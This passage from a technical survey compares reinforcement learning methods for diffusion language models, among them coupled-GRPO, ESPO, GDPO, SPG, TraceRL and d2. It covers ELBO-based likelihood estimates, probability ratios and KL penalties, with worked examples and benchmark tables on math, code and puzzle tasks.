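| Coupled-GRPO, leave-one-out | 70.7 | 62.2 | 79.6 | 68.5 | 41.2 |
| Fully masked answer only | 66.5 | 59.1 | 77.0 | 65.1 | 38.0 |
| Independent masks | 68.9 | 62.8 | 78.3 | 66.4 | 40.4 |

The leave-one-out version compares each answer's reward with the average of the other answers in its group, instead of the average of the whole group. This changes less than it seems to. As Gong and colleagues define the two advantages, for a group of $G$ answers,

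$$r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\Big(r_i-\frac1G\sum_{j}r_j\Big)$$

so the leave-one-out version only multiplies every advantage by the same constant, which is 8/7 for a group of eight. Yet HumanEval+ fell from 68.3 to 62.2, a difference of ten problems. A constant factor this close to 1 should not matter so much, so most of the difference probably reflects chance variation between training runs.

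With that much noise, the evidence for complementary masks is weak. Independent masks scored slightly higher on HumanEval+ than the leave-one-out version and tied the standard version on BigCodeBench. There is stronger evidence for leaving part of the answer unmasked, because both coupled versions beat the fully masked one on all five benchmarks. The fully masked version still improved on the starting model on MBPP, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, but it scored 5.5 points lower on HumanEval.

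Gong and colleagues also applied ordinary GRPO to Qwen2.5-Coder, an autoregressive model, after fine-tuning it on the same instructions as DiffuCoder. Its average on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ rose by 3.1 points, compared with 4.4 for DiffuCoder with coupled-GRPO, even though the autoregressive model has exact likelihoods. Qwen2.5-Coder started higher and still finished ahead, at 73.9 against 67.9.

Coupled-GRPO also made DiffuCoder fill in answers in a less strictly left-to-right order, and the trained model lost less accuracy when Gong and colleagues halved the number of decoding steps. Reinforcement learning may therefore make it easier for diffusion models to generate several tokens at once, which is what makes them fast.

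DiffuCoder's explanation of what goes wrong when training on fully masked answers is less convincing. In the first decoding step, the network is much more confident about positions just after the prompt than about later ones, a pattern the paper calls an entropy sink. The paper argues that training on fully masked answers therefore changes early tokens too strongly, but it attributes this to their high entropy, which means low confidence. If the network is confident about the early tokens, raising their log-probabilities should produce smaller gradients, not larger ones.

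### DACA-GRPO: credit for decisive steps

All three methods give every token in an answer the same advantage. Monsefi, Culver and colleagues (2026) argue in *DACA-GRPO* that some unmasking steps, such as one that settles an operator in a calculation, matter more than others. DACA-GRPO adds two components to an existing method, one that assigns credit to steps and one that improves the likelihood estimate.

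The first component, denoising progress scores, uses the predictions that decoding discards at each step. A step's score is how much it raises the log-probability of the final answer's tokens, averaged over the positions still masked after the step. In the two-token example, revealing A raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.9, so the step that reveals A scores $\ln(0.9/0.5)=0.59$.

DACA-GRPO then standardises each step's score across the group of answers to the same prompt and adjusts the advantage of the tokens revealed at that step:

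$$\tilde A_{i,k}=A_i\,(1+\lambda\,\bar\delta_{i,k})$$

where $\bar\delta_{i,k}$ is the standardised score of the step that revealed token $k$ in answer $i$. With the default $\lambda=0.1$ and six answers per prompt, the multiplier stays between about 0.8 and 1.2. If the answer earned a low reward, a high score increases the penalty, because that step made the model more confident in a bad answer. The scores need no extra forward passes and add at most 3.2% to the running time.

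The second component, stratified masking, addresses the blind spot. It divides the answer's tokens into $K$ groups and masks one group at a time, so with $K=4$ three quarters of the answer is always visible. By itself, this would overstate the likelihood. In "A B" with two groups, each token's prediction uses the other token, and the product is $0.8\times0.9=0.72$, far above the true 0.425. Monsefi and colleagues average these log-probabilities with the fully masked ones, which lowers the estimate to 0.424. The combined estimate takes $K+1$ passes. Coupled-GRPO uses the same kind of average but varies the amount of visible text between draws.

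Monsefi and colleagues applied DACA-GRPO to diffu-GRPO and two other methods. The largest gains on any benchmark were 4.8 percentage points in math, 7.4 in code and 14.1 in producing JSON that follows a given schema. On Countdown and Sudoku, they used only the progress scores and gained up to 36.3 points. These are the best results across several methods and tasks, not averages. The 36.3-point gain is surprising because the advantages changed by no more than about a fifth, which suggests that training on these puzzles is very sensitive to small changes.

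The experiments give only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the likelihood estimate. Monsefi and colleagues hypothesise that stratified masking reduces the estimate's error, but they test this by measuring task accuracy, which also depends on other parts of training.

### Later models with higher scores

The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. The full d1 recipe reached 82.1 on GSM8K and 40.2 on MATH500 at its best answer length. Before any preference training, Fast-dLLM-v2, the block diffusion model in Meta's comparison, matched the GSM8K score and scored about 20 points higher on the full MATH benchmark than d1 did on MATH500. On Sudoku, d1's best score was 22.1. The later SPG method scored far higher with the same LLaDA model, though its prompt included solved puzzles.

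*Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) reports the best results on many coding benchmarks among diffusion models of about 8 billion parameters. Its model also outperforms Seed-Coder, an autoregressive model of the same size, on almost all of them. The paper attributes this mainly to a better curriculum and training design for the diffusion model itself.

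## Whole-answer likelihood bounds in reinforcement learning

Token-level versions of GRPO need a probability for each token. In a model with no fixed generation order, that probability depends on which other tokens are masked, and no single choice of masks is correct.

One candidate is the token's share of the ELBO, which UniGRPO and coupled-GRPO approximate. In the two-token example, B's share is the average of ln 0.5 (both tokens masked) and ln 0.9 (A visible), which is −0.40. A's share is −0.46, and the two add up to the ELBO of −0.857. But −0.40 corresponds to a probability of 0.67, which the network does not give B in any unmasking order. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* therefore argues that the ELBO is meaningful only as a bound on the whole answer's log-likelihood, and that reinforcement learning should use it only for whole answers.

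### ESPO: one ratio per answer

The method built on this argument is ELBO-based sequence-level policy optimization (ESPO). It treats the writing of a whole answer as a single action and gives answer $o_i$, with $L$ tokens, a single ratio:

$$\rho_i=\exp\left(\frac{\mathcal B_\theta(o_i\mid x)-\mathcal B_{\rm old}(o_i\mid x)}{L}\right)$$

This ratio replaces the token ratios in GRPO's clipped objective, and the advantages stay the same.

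The division by $L$ comes from GSPO, a method for autoregressive models. Without it, small changes add up. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.02, the ELBO of a 256-token answer rises by 5.12 and the ratio is 167, far outside any clipping range. With the division, the ratio is 1.02. The undivided version was unusable in ESPO's experiments. However, the divided ratio no longer measures how much the probability of the answer has changed. A clip at 1.2 limits the average change per token, but over 256 tokens it still allows a factor of about $10^{20}$.

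To test the two design choices separately, the developers trained LLaDA on small Sudoku puzzles with each combination of ratio (token or whole-answer) and likelihood estimate (one-pass or ELBO). Both versions with the one-pass estimate learned little. The version with token ratios and ELBO shares did well at first and then collapsed. Only the version with the whole-answer ratio and the ELBO learned quickly and stayed stable.

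The ESPO paper attributes the collapse to splitting the ELBO among tokens, which has no basis in probability theory. Noise from random masking may be the more direct cause. In the first update after generation, when all ratios equal 1, the token-level and whole-answer objectives have exactly the same gradient if they use the same masks. Their gradients differ only in later updates, and ESPO makes eight updates per batch. If a draw masks just one of an answer's 256 tokens, the ELBO gives that token a weight of 256, so a change of 0.02 in its log-probability produces a token ratio of 167. The whole-answer ratio divides the weighted change by 256 before exponentiating, which gives 1.02.

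### Estimating the KL penalty

A similar problem affects the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With $\Delta=\mathcal B_\theta(o_i)-\mathcal B_{\rm ref}(o_i)$, there are three common estimates:

| Name | Formula | Value at $\Delta=-10$ | Result on Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | $\Delta$ | −10 | some progress, then collapse |
| $k_2$ | $\Delta^2/2$ | 50 | stable, highest reward |
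| $k_3$ | $e^{-\Delta}-1+\Delta$ | about 22,000 | stuck at a low reward |

GRPO normally estimates the KL divergence with $k_3$, which is stable for single tokens but can become extremely large for whole answers because it exponentiates the log-likelihood ratio. The $k_1$ estimate is correct on average, but its gradient averages to zero, so it does not keep the model close to the reference model. ESPO uses $k_2$, whose gradient is correct on average when the log-likelihoods are exact.

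The better penalty, $k_2$, does not explain ESPO's lead by itself. When diffu-GRPO used $k_2$, its Sudoku accuracy at 256 tokens fell from 24.1 to 23.1.

### Results on LLaDA and Dream

ESPO estimates each ELBO from two draws, each paired with its complementary mask as in coupled-GRPO, and shares masks between models as in VRPO. The developers trained a separate model for each task with 256-token answers. These are the average accuracies over answers of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, with wd1, a method described further below, as a second baseline:

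| | GSM8K | MATH | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 75.9 | 37.0 | 18.7 | 15.7 |
| + diffu-GRPO | 78.0 | 37.7 | 33.9 | 22.2 |
| + wd1 | 80.1 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 23.1 |
| + ESPO | 82.0 | 39.5 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| Dream 7B Instruct | 79.3 | 44.0 | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| + diffu-GRPO | 80.2 | 45.1 | 30.8 | 61.7 |
| + wd1 | 80.5 | 45.8 | 36.3 | 33.0 |
| + ESPO | 81.3 | 46.0 | 66.8 | 71.8 |

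The gains are very large on puzzles but small on math. On Dream, ESPO leads wd1 by only 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.2 on MATH. The Dream results also weaken the case against the one-pass estimate, since diffu-GRPO, which uses that estimate, raised the model's Sudoku accuracy from 8.5 to 61.7.

The Sudoku gain on Dream came mostly from ESPO teaching the model to solve the puzzles in a long answer that includes reasoning. Dream could already solve such puzzles when answering directly. Its developers use a different prompt and allow only 24 tokens, so the model has to give the solution directly. In that setting, Dream solves 98.1% of the puzzles before any reinforcement learning and 98.0% after ESPO.

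For code, the developers trained all of LLaDA's weights, and average accuracy rose from 37.8 to 45.4 on MBPP and from 37.8 to 40.1 on HumanEval. In the same evaluation, LLaDA 1.5 scored 39.4 on MBPP and 40.3 on HumanEval.

Extra draws lengthen training proportionally less here than in DPO because generating the answers takes most of the compute. With 256 decoding steps and eight updates per batch, going from one draw to four raised the time for 100 training steps by 61%, from 5.6 to 9.1 hours. In VRPO, which generates no answers during training, the same change would make training take nearly four times as long. Two or four draws made training converge much faster than one on Sudoku but helped little on Countdown.

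### GDPO: fixed masking levels

*Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* introduces group diffusion policy optimization (GDPO), which also uses a whole-answer ratio but chooses its few draws differently. Most of the noise in an ELBO estimate comes from the random masking level, but the researchers found that the average loss rises smoothly and steadily with that level. The ELBO is the area under this loss curve with the sign reversed, and because the curve is smooth, numerical integration can estimate the area from a few well-chosen masking levels.

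GDPO therefore fixes the masking levels $t_1,\dots,t_N$ in advance by Gaussian quadrature, a standard rule for choosing points and weights $w_n$, and draws one random mask pattern at each:

$$\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{w_n}{t_n}\sum_{i\in M_n}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_{t_n})$$

where $M_n$ is the set of positions masked at level $t_n$. The researchers call this semi-deterministic Monte Carlo, because the levels are fixed and only the patterns are random.

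For "A B", the average estimate falls linearly with $t$, from −0.33 near $t=0$ to −1.39 at $t=1$. Using the single masking level $t=0.5$ therefore gives the exact ELBO of −0.857 on average. The mask patterns still vary a lot in an answer this short, but in a 256-token answer, masking at $t=0.5$ nearly always hides between 110 and 150 tokens.

On 1,000 web texts, the fixed levels gave smaller errors and less variance than random ones for the same number of forward passes, with most of the benefit from just two or three levels. However, they introduce a small systematic error that repeating the estimate does not remove, because a two-point integration rule is exact only for simple curves. Estimates from random levels are correct on average.

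According to scores collected in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, GDPO scored 82.8 on GSM8K and 39.6 on MATH500 with 256-token answers, compared with 80.6 and 36.0 for diffu-GRPO. It also scored higher on HumanEval (39.6 versus 39.0) and MBPP (50.6 versus 45.5).

Anyone implementing GDPO should check how it handles answer length. The GDPO paper's loss computes the ratio without dividing by length, then divides each answer's term by its length. ESPO's developers found the undivided ratio unusable. Monsefi and colleagues, who built on GDPO, write the ratio with the length division inside the exponential, as in ESPO.

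More draws also take more memory. The exponential in the ratio applies to the average of all draws, so ordinary backpropagation has to keep the intermediate results of every forward pass until the last one is done. Boundary-guided policy optimization (BGPO) avoids this by replacing the objective with a lower bound that is a sum of one term per draw. Let $d_j$ be the log-ratio from draw $j$ and $\bar d$ the average. For a good answer, BGPO uses $e^{\bar d}\ge 1+\bar d$, where the right side is a sum over draws. For a bad one, $e^{\bar d}$ is at most the average of the $e^{d_j}$, so penalising that average also gives a lower bound. Training can then process one draw at a time and add up the gradients, so memory no longer grows with the number of draws. With shared masks, all $d_j$ are zero at the first update after generation, so the bound and the original objective have the same value and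 gradient at that point.

### Lowering the bound without lowering the likelihood

Better sampling gives a better estimate of the ELBO, but the ELBO is still unreliable for making bad answers less likely. Because it is a lower bound, raising it far enough must raise the likelihood, but lowering it may not lower the likelihood. DPO has this problem with the worse answer of each pair, and GRPO has it with every answer that scores below its group's average.

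Suppose "A B" is a wrong answer and training lowers its ELBO. Training can do this by raising the probability of B once A is visible from 0.9 to 0.99, and cutting the probability of A once B is visible from 0.8 to 0.01. The probabilities of A and B when both are masked stay at 0.5. The probability of generating "A B" is then $0.5\times0.99=0.495$ if A is revealed first and $0.5\times0.01=0.005$ if B is revealed first.

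| | Before | After | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| True likelihood (average) | 0.425 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| ELBO, as a probability | 0.424 | 0.05 | 8.5 |

The wrong answer's probability, as estimated by the ELBO, has fallen almost to zero, but the model still generates that answer a quarter of the time. With left-to-right decoding, the model generates it 49.5% of the time, up from 45% before.

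Training tends to reach such cases because the ELBO averages logarithms, so the incentive to shrink a probability does not weaken as that probability approaches zero. Cutting the 0.01 further to 0.001 would lower the ELBO, expressed as a probability, by another factor of 3.2, while the true likelihood would fall by less than 1%.

### SPG: an upper bound for bad answers

*SPG*, short for sandwiched policy gradient, proposes to raise a lower bound for good answers and reduce an upper bound for bad ones. For a group of $G$ answers, it maximises

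$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\times\begin{cases}\mathcal B_\theta(o_i\mid x) & \text{if } A_i\ge0\\[2pt] \mathcal U_\theta(o_i\mid x) & \text{if } A_i<0\end{cases}$$

where the upper bound, apart from a constant, is

$$\mathcal U_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac1\kappa\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\,\mathbb E_{t,\,y_t}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[i\in M]}{t}\;p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_t)^{\kappa}\right]$$

The factor $\mathbf 1[i\in M]$ is 1 if token $i$ is masked and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa\ge1$ is a setting that the paper calls $\beta$. The formula resembles the ELBO, but it takes the logarithm after averaging over masks instead of before.

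In the example with $\kappa=1$, this means averaging each token's two probabilities and multiplying the results. This gives $0.65\times0.70=0.455$ before the change and $0.255\times0.745=0.19$ afterwards, a fall by a factor of 2.4, which is much closer to the true 1.7 than the ELBO's 8.5. The upper bound also has a more useful gradient. After the change, token A has probability 0.5 in one context and 0.01 in the other. The ELBO weights the two log-probabilities equally, while the upper bound puts 98% of the weight on the first, which is the prediction that still makes the wrong answer likely.

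Without the constant, the formula gives 0.19, which is below the true likelihood of 0.25, so it is not an upper bound. The constant doesn't affect training because it doesn't depend on the model's weights. But for the small values of $\kappa$ that SPG uses, the constant grows without limit as the number of decoding steps increases, and the formula assumes infinitely many steps. The full bound therefore gives almost no information about how likely an answer is, and the argument for using it depends on the direction of its gradient.

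SPG's upper bound takes the logarithm of an average, so estimating it from a few draws gives a biased result. To address this, the final version penalises bad answers using an equal mixture of the upper bound and the ELBO. SPG also chooses its masks to resemble LLaDA's block-by-block decoding. It picks a block at random, masks part of it, masks everything after it and leaves the earlier blocks mostly visible.

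### Where SPG's gains come from

SPG's developers trained LLaDA 8B Instruct with four ways of handling bad answers, all with block-wise masks. The scores are averages over three answer lengths:

| Treatment of bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower the ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Lower the upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
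| Lower the mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Punishing bad answers through the ELBO works much better than not punishing them, despite the problem described above. The mixture adds a smaller but consistent gain of 1.0 to 7.6 points. On Countdown, the choice of masks matters at least as much. Replacing random masks with block-wise ones raised the mixture's score from 62.8 to 69.9 and the pure upper bound's from 45.4 to 69.3.

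SPG beat the developers' version of UniGRPO by about 22 points on Countdown and 27 on Sudoku, averaged over the three lengths. The variant of SPG that uses only the ELBO beat UniGRPO by 19 points on each. Most of SPG's advantage on puzzles therefore comes from the masks and the simpler objective, which has no ratios, clipping or KL penalty, rather than from the upper bound.

The upper bound is also sensitive to its setting, $\kappa$. Used alone on Sudoku, it scored 86.1 with $\kappa=1$, 37.7 with $\kappa=1.5$ and 29.3 with $\kappa=2$. The developers chose $\kappa$ for each task by test accuracy, which favours the versions that use $\kappa$ over the ELBO, which has no such setting to tune.

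A simpler way around the lower-bound problem would be to add a constant to all rewards so that none is negative, since training would then only raise ELBOs. With exact likelihoods, this would not change the average gradient. In SPG's experiments, the better of two objectives trained this way reached 31.6 on Countdown, against 69.9 for the mixture.

### Keeping the bound tight

Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DiPOD*, argue that a valid bound on the training objective does not guarantee that each update goes in the right direction. The ELBO equals the log-likelihood minus a gap, so its gradient is the log-likelihood's gradient minus the gap's. When reinforcement learning starts, pre-training has already made the gap small, and both the ELBO and SPG's upper bound give nearly correct gradients. As reinforcement learning widens the gap, part of each update goes into changing the gap instead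 of the likelihood. They call this double drift because the ELBO drifts away from the likelihood, and the updates then drift away from those that would raise the reward.

They address this by continually narrowing the gap. Each update also raises the ELBO of the answers that the model has just written, whether they are good or bad. For a model with exact likelihoods, this extra term would average to zero, because raising the probability of every answer in proportion to how often the model writes it changes nothing. With the ELBO, the term's only average effect is therefore to narrow the gap.

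For an objective that multiplies advantages by ELBOs, the extra term is the same as adding a constant to every advantage. This is a mild form of the reward shift that failed in SPG's experiments. A small constant leaves the worst answers with a negative weight, while the shift in those experiments was large enough that no answer had a negative weight. Jiang and colleagues report more stable training and higher rewards than earlier methods, and nearly perfect Sudoku accuracy without solved examples in the prompt.

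### Noisy ratios and unstable training

ESPO and GDPO still exponentiate a noisy estimate of the log-ratio. If the true log-ratio is 0 and the estimate is +2 or −2 with equal probability, the ratio should be 1, but its average is $(e^2+e^{-2})/2\approx3.8$. In *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt the theorem behind VRPO to GRPO. They prove that the variance of the estimated ELBO difference bounds both the bias and the added variance of the loss, and they warn that inflated ratios can make gradients explode.

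One method leaves less to estimate by changing how the model generates answers. It copies 5% of the tokens from answers the model wrote earlier and fills in the last part of the answer in a single step. Training took 13.1% less time than with diffu-GRPO, and accuracy on logic puzzles was up to 81.7% higher, in relative terms, than with GRPO using an ordinary ELBO estimate.

GRPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. For a bad answer with a large ratio, both terms are negative and the unclipped one is smaller, so clipping has no effect. An estimated log-ratio that is too high by 2 therefore multiplies the penalty by 7.4. This lack of clipping is useful when likelihoods are exact, because a bad answer that has become more likely should be penalized more, but with noisy estimates it lets random errors into the update. StableDRL clips every ratio regardless of the sign of the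 advantage. It also divides by the sum of the ratios instead of the number of answers, so that a few inflated ratios cannot enlarge the whole update.

The wd1 method, by Tang and colleagues (2025), has no ratio at all. In the form given by Monsefi and colleagues, its loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(w_i^{+}-w_i^{-}\big)\log p_\theta(o_i\mid x),\qquad w^{+}=\mathrm{softmax}(A),\quad w^{-}=\mathrm{softmax}(-A)$$

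where softmax turns the group's advantages into positive weights that sum to one. If one answer in four is correct, its net weight is 0.74 and each wrong answer has −0.25. The weights depend only on the rewards, so errors in the likelihood estimate cannot inflate them, and training does not need separate passes for the old and reference models.

wd1 keeps diffu-GRPO's one-pass estimate and its limitations, and it puts no limit on how far training can lower the log-probability of a bad answer. In the ESPO comparison on LLaDA, wd1 beat diffu-GRPO by 14 points on Countdown, 2 on GSM8K and 1 on Sudoku, but scored slightly lower on MATH. In ESPO's code experiments, which trained all of LLaDA's weights, gradient norms reached the thousands and training collapsed under wd1's default settings. Careful tuning made training stable, but average accuracy still ended slightly below the starting model's,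 with scores of 37.2 on HumanEval and 36.5 on MBPP.

### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Sudoku shows how much the evaluation matters. The puzzles are 4×4 grids in all three of these papers, and the answers have 256 tokens:

| Sudoku accuracy | *d1* | ESPO paper | SPG paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 6.7 | 16.2 | 27.7 |
| diffu-GRPO | 12.9 | 24.1 | 32.5 |
| wd1 | not tested | 22.0 | 32.1 |
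| The paper's own new method | 12.9 | 84.7 | 94.0 |

The untrained model in the SPG paper scores more than twice as high as the version trained with diffu-GRPO in *d1*. SPG's prompts include three solved puzzles, while ESPO's includes one, and SPG's test set contains only solutions that never occur in training. The last row is therefore not good evidence that SPG is better than ESPO. On Countdown, ESPO scores higher, with 82.0 against SPG's 70.7 at the same length.

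Differences in evaluation also affect the math scores. ESPO fills in one token per step on math problems, while SPG fills in two. ESPO reports results on MATH, while SPG and GDPO use the MATH500 subset. The papers also choose checkpoints differently. *d1* reports the best checkpoint for each answer length, SPG reports the one with the best average over three lengths, and ESPO reports one taken once the training reward has levelled off. GDPO's summary chart shows the best score across three answer lengths for each task.

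Scores can shift even with the same code. SPG's developers report 86.1 on GSM8K at 256 tokens, but *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* lists 83.9 from a rerun of their public code. This 2.2-point difference is larger than SPG's remaining 1.1-point lead over GDPO at that length. At 512 tokens, GDPO leads by 0.5 points.

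## Training on the unmasking path, or without likelihoods

The ELBO averages over unmasking orders that the model mostly never used. An alternative is to score only the path that the model actually took to its answer. Every path ends in exactly one answer, so the average reward over answers equals the average reward over paths, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[r]=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,\tau_T)\sum_{k=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_k\mid x,\tau_{k-1})\right]$$

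The sum over all other paths to the same answer is gone, and each remaining term uses a prediction the network made while generating the answer. In GRPO, the ratios compare those predictions between the current model and its old copy. dTRPO uses the same kind of ratio offline, on paths it constructs from stored answers.

The drawback is the compute required. Scoring a 256-token answer written in 128 steps takes 128 forward passes, and training has to backpropagate through each of them, whereas diffu-GRPO needs one forward pass.

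### Random masks and the order of decoding

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models*, first used ordinary fine-tuning to measure how much the choice of masks matters. They trained Dream 7B Instruct on 2,000 worked solutions from Qwen2.5 models, hiding different parts of the text in each run, and then tested it on MATH500:

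| Masks used in fine-tuning | Tokens processed (millions) | Tokens trained on (millions) | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random over the whole answer, 1 draw | 1.1 | 0.6 | 39.6 |
| Random over the whole answer, 35 draws | 39.2 | 20.0 | 45.1 |
| Random within one 16-token block at a time, 1 draw | 39.2 | 0.6 | 52.6 |
| Random within one 16-token block at a time, 2 draws | 78.4 | 1.1 | 53.4 |
| The model's own decoding order | 39.2 | 1.1 | 54.4 |

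Most of the improvement came from going through the blocks from left to right with the earlier text complete, which added 7.5 points for the same number of processed tokens. Following the model's own order added only another 1.0 to 1.8 points, or five to nine questions. On SDAR-4B-Chat, a block diffusion model with four-token blocks, following the model's own order added 0.9 points over random masks within blocks. The experiment is therefore good evidence for matching the block order but weak evidence for matching the exact token order.

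### TraceRL and the TraDo models

Recovering a decoding order for existing text takes extra work, but in reinforcement learning the model generates the answers itself, so the order is already available. Wang and colleagues use this order in TraceRL, which keeps GRPO's clipped objective and computes each token's probability ratio from the partly masked text just before the model revealed that token.

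To save passes, TraceRL merges every $s$ neighbouring steps into one. If the model wrote 256 tokens one at a time, $s=8$ reduces 256 passes to 32, but treats each group of eight tokens as if the model had predicted them all from the same text. Block diffusion models need less of this approximation. A four-token block takes at most four steps. Block attention can score the first step of every block in one pass, the second step of every block in another, and so on, so four passes are enough for an answer of any length.

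TraceRL can also use a value model, the second network that GRPO dropped. The value model is itself a diffusion model and predicts the reward from the partly masked text. With the default settings, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction for that token, so different steps in one answer can receive different credit. In tests on the 4B model, training fluctuated less with the value model. The 8B model was trained without one.

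Wang and colleagues applied TraceRL to two SDAR models, using 8,000 hard problems from the MATH training set and 6,000 programming problems. They named the results TraDo. These are the scores under the slower, more accurate of two decoding settings. AIME 2024 is a set of competition problems, and the LiveBench questions here test programming:

| | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench v2 | LiveBench |
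|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR-4B-Chat | 70.2 | 5.0 | 90.2 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| TraDo-4B-Instruct | 75.6 | 8.3 | 91.2 | 18.7 | 12.9 |
| SDAR-8B-Chat | 74.3 | 11.8 | 91.1 | 18.5 | 11.5 |
| TraDo-8B-Instruct | 78.5 | 13.3 | 92.3 | 25.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.0 | 8.2 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 31.1 |

The 4B model clearly loses to the larger autoregressive Qwen2.5 on code but beats it on all three math tests, though by only 0.1 points on AIME. Much of the math strength predates TraceRL, since SDAR-8B-Chat already matched Qwen2.5 on MATH500. Another model, TraDo-8B-Thinking, reached 87.4 on MATH500 and 35.5 on AIME 2024, but its training also included long worked solutions, so the scores do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

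In a direct comparison on SDAR, TraceRL reached higher accuracy than training with random or complementary masks inside each block. TraceRL also adapted a model from four-token to eight-token blocks. Decoding with the larger blocks without further training lowered the MATH500 score from 67.4 to 60.2, and 100 steps of TraceRL raised it to 67.7. *T★* (2026) builds on TraceRL to enlarge the blocks gradually.

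Wang and colleagues also report a 15.4% speedup on MATH500. The 4B model filled in more tokens per step, 2.63 instead of 2.28, but its answers grew longer, so the number of steps per answer fell only from 240 to 229. For the 8B model, the number of steps per answer rose from 228 to 240.

### Two estimators in d2

*d2* (Wang, Turok and colleagues, 2025) offers one estimator for ordinary masked diffusion models and another for models with a special attention pattern. The first, StepMerge, resembles TraceRL's merging. It cuts the path into $N$ segments and runs the network once at the start of each. With $N=1$ the whole answer is masked, as in diffu-GRPO, and with one segment per step the result is exact. For the two-token answer "A B" with A revealed first, $N=1$ gives a probability of 0.25 and $N=2$ gives the correct 0.45.

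The d2 paper criticises TraceRL's merging for lacking a theoretical justification and proves a bound on its own error. For an answer of $L$ tokens written in $T$ steps, the KL divergence between the exact and the merged path distributions is at most

$$L\log\Big(\frac TN+1\Big)+L\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the predictions can change within a segment. This guarantee is very loose. For 256 tokens, 128 steps and 16 segments, the first term alone is 562. With 128 segments nothing merges and the true error is zero, but the term is still 177. Measurements on LLaDA are more useful here, and they confirm that the error shrinks as $N$ grows. On Sudoku, 16 segments did about as well as 32 or 64 and took much less compute, while very small values of $N$ did not train reliably.

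The second estimator, AnyOrder, scores the entire path in one pass. It doubles the input so that every position appears once with its token and once as a mask. An attention pattern then lets each mask draw only on itself and the tokens revealed earlier in the path. The score is exact only if the model also generated its answer under these restrictions. LLaDA does not generate this way, because all its positions attend to one another. On LLaDA's own answers, AnyOrder gave an average log-probability per token of −3.05 instead of the true −0.13, which corresponds to a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.88.

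AnyOrder therefore requires a model trained for it. One such model, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the *Set Diffusion* paper, improved from 62% to 67% accuracy on GSM8K with AnyOrder, and to 63% with diffu-GRPO using the same compute.

StepMerge also beat diffu-GRPO at equal compute on LLaDA and Dream. On Dream, GSM8K accuracy rose from 71% to 73% with diffu-GRPO and to 80% with StepMerge, while Sudoku accuracy rose from 14% to 79% and 91%, respectively. On code, the two methods were nearly level for 256-token answers (39.0 each on HumanEval), but at 512 tokens StepMerge led by 40.9 to 34.8. Several passes along the path are thus a better use of compute than a single pass over a fully masked answer.

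*A Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation differently, by scoring only a sample of the steps. This version reached 88.2% on Sudoku without solved examples in the prompt.

### Credit for choosing positions

TraceRL and d2 score the tokens that the model wrote but not its choice of where to write them. That choice can decide whether an answer is right, for instance when a model commits to a final number before the calculation. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* treats it as a second action at every step, so the log-probability of a path becomes

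$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_\theta(\text{tokens at step }k)+\log p_\theta(\text{positions at step }k)\Big]$$

Ordinary confidence-based decoding always fills the positions where the model is most confident, so the choice of positions has no probability to train. The method therefore draws positions at random, in proportion to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the probability of the token proposed for a position and $\tau$ is a temperature. If two masked positions have proposals with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the default $\tau=0.5$ gives weights of 0.81 and 0.09, and the model fills the first position 90% of the time. Training can then make a choice of position more or less likely, and the extra term comes from the same forward passes as the token probabilities.

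The researchers used StepMerge with 32 segments and scored 12 of them in each update. They also ran it without the position term, which gives an unusually clean comparison. On LLaDA with 256-token answers:

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* | 85.9 | 42.2 | 43.1 | 52.8 |
| The same without the position term | 83.3 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 50.1 |
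| SPG | 83.9 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 50.6 |

The position term added 2.2 to 4.3 points on each of these four tasks at all three answer lengths. Final accuracy on GSM8K varied by at most 0.2 across three random seeds.

In the last two rows, scoring the actual path without the position term did no better than SPG's whole-answer bounds, and SPG was slightly ahead in nine of the twelve comparisons. So d2's advantage over diffu-GRPO does not extend to the better whole-answer methods, at least on these tasks.

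Path scoring also took more computation per update. On GSM8K, using eight H100 GPUs, the mask-aware method completed 290 steps an hour, compared with 360 for SPG. It still reached SPG's final accuracy sooner, after about 15 hours instead of 18.

An earlier method, LLaDOU, also learns which positions to unmask, but with a separate network module trained from scratch. It scored 84.3 on GSM8K at 256 tokens when it replayed the full path, and used about 800 GPU-hours, compared with 160 for the mask-aware method.

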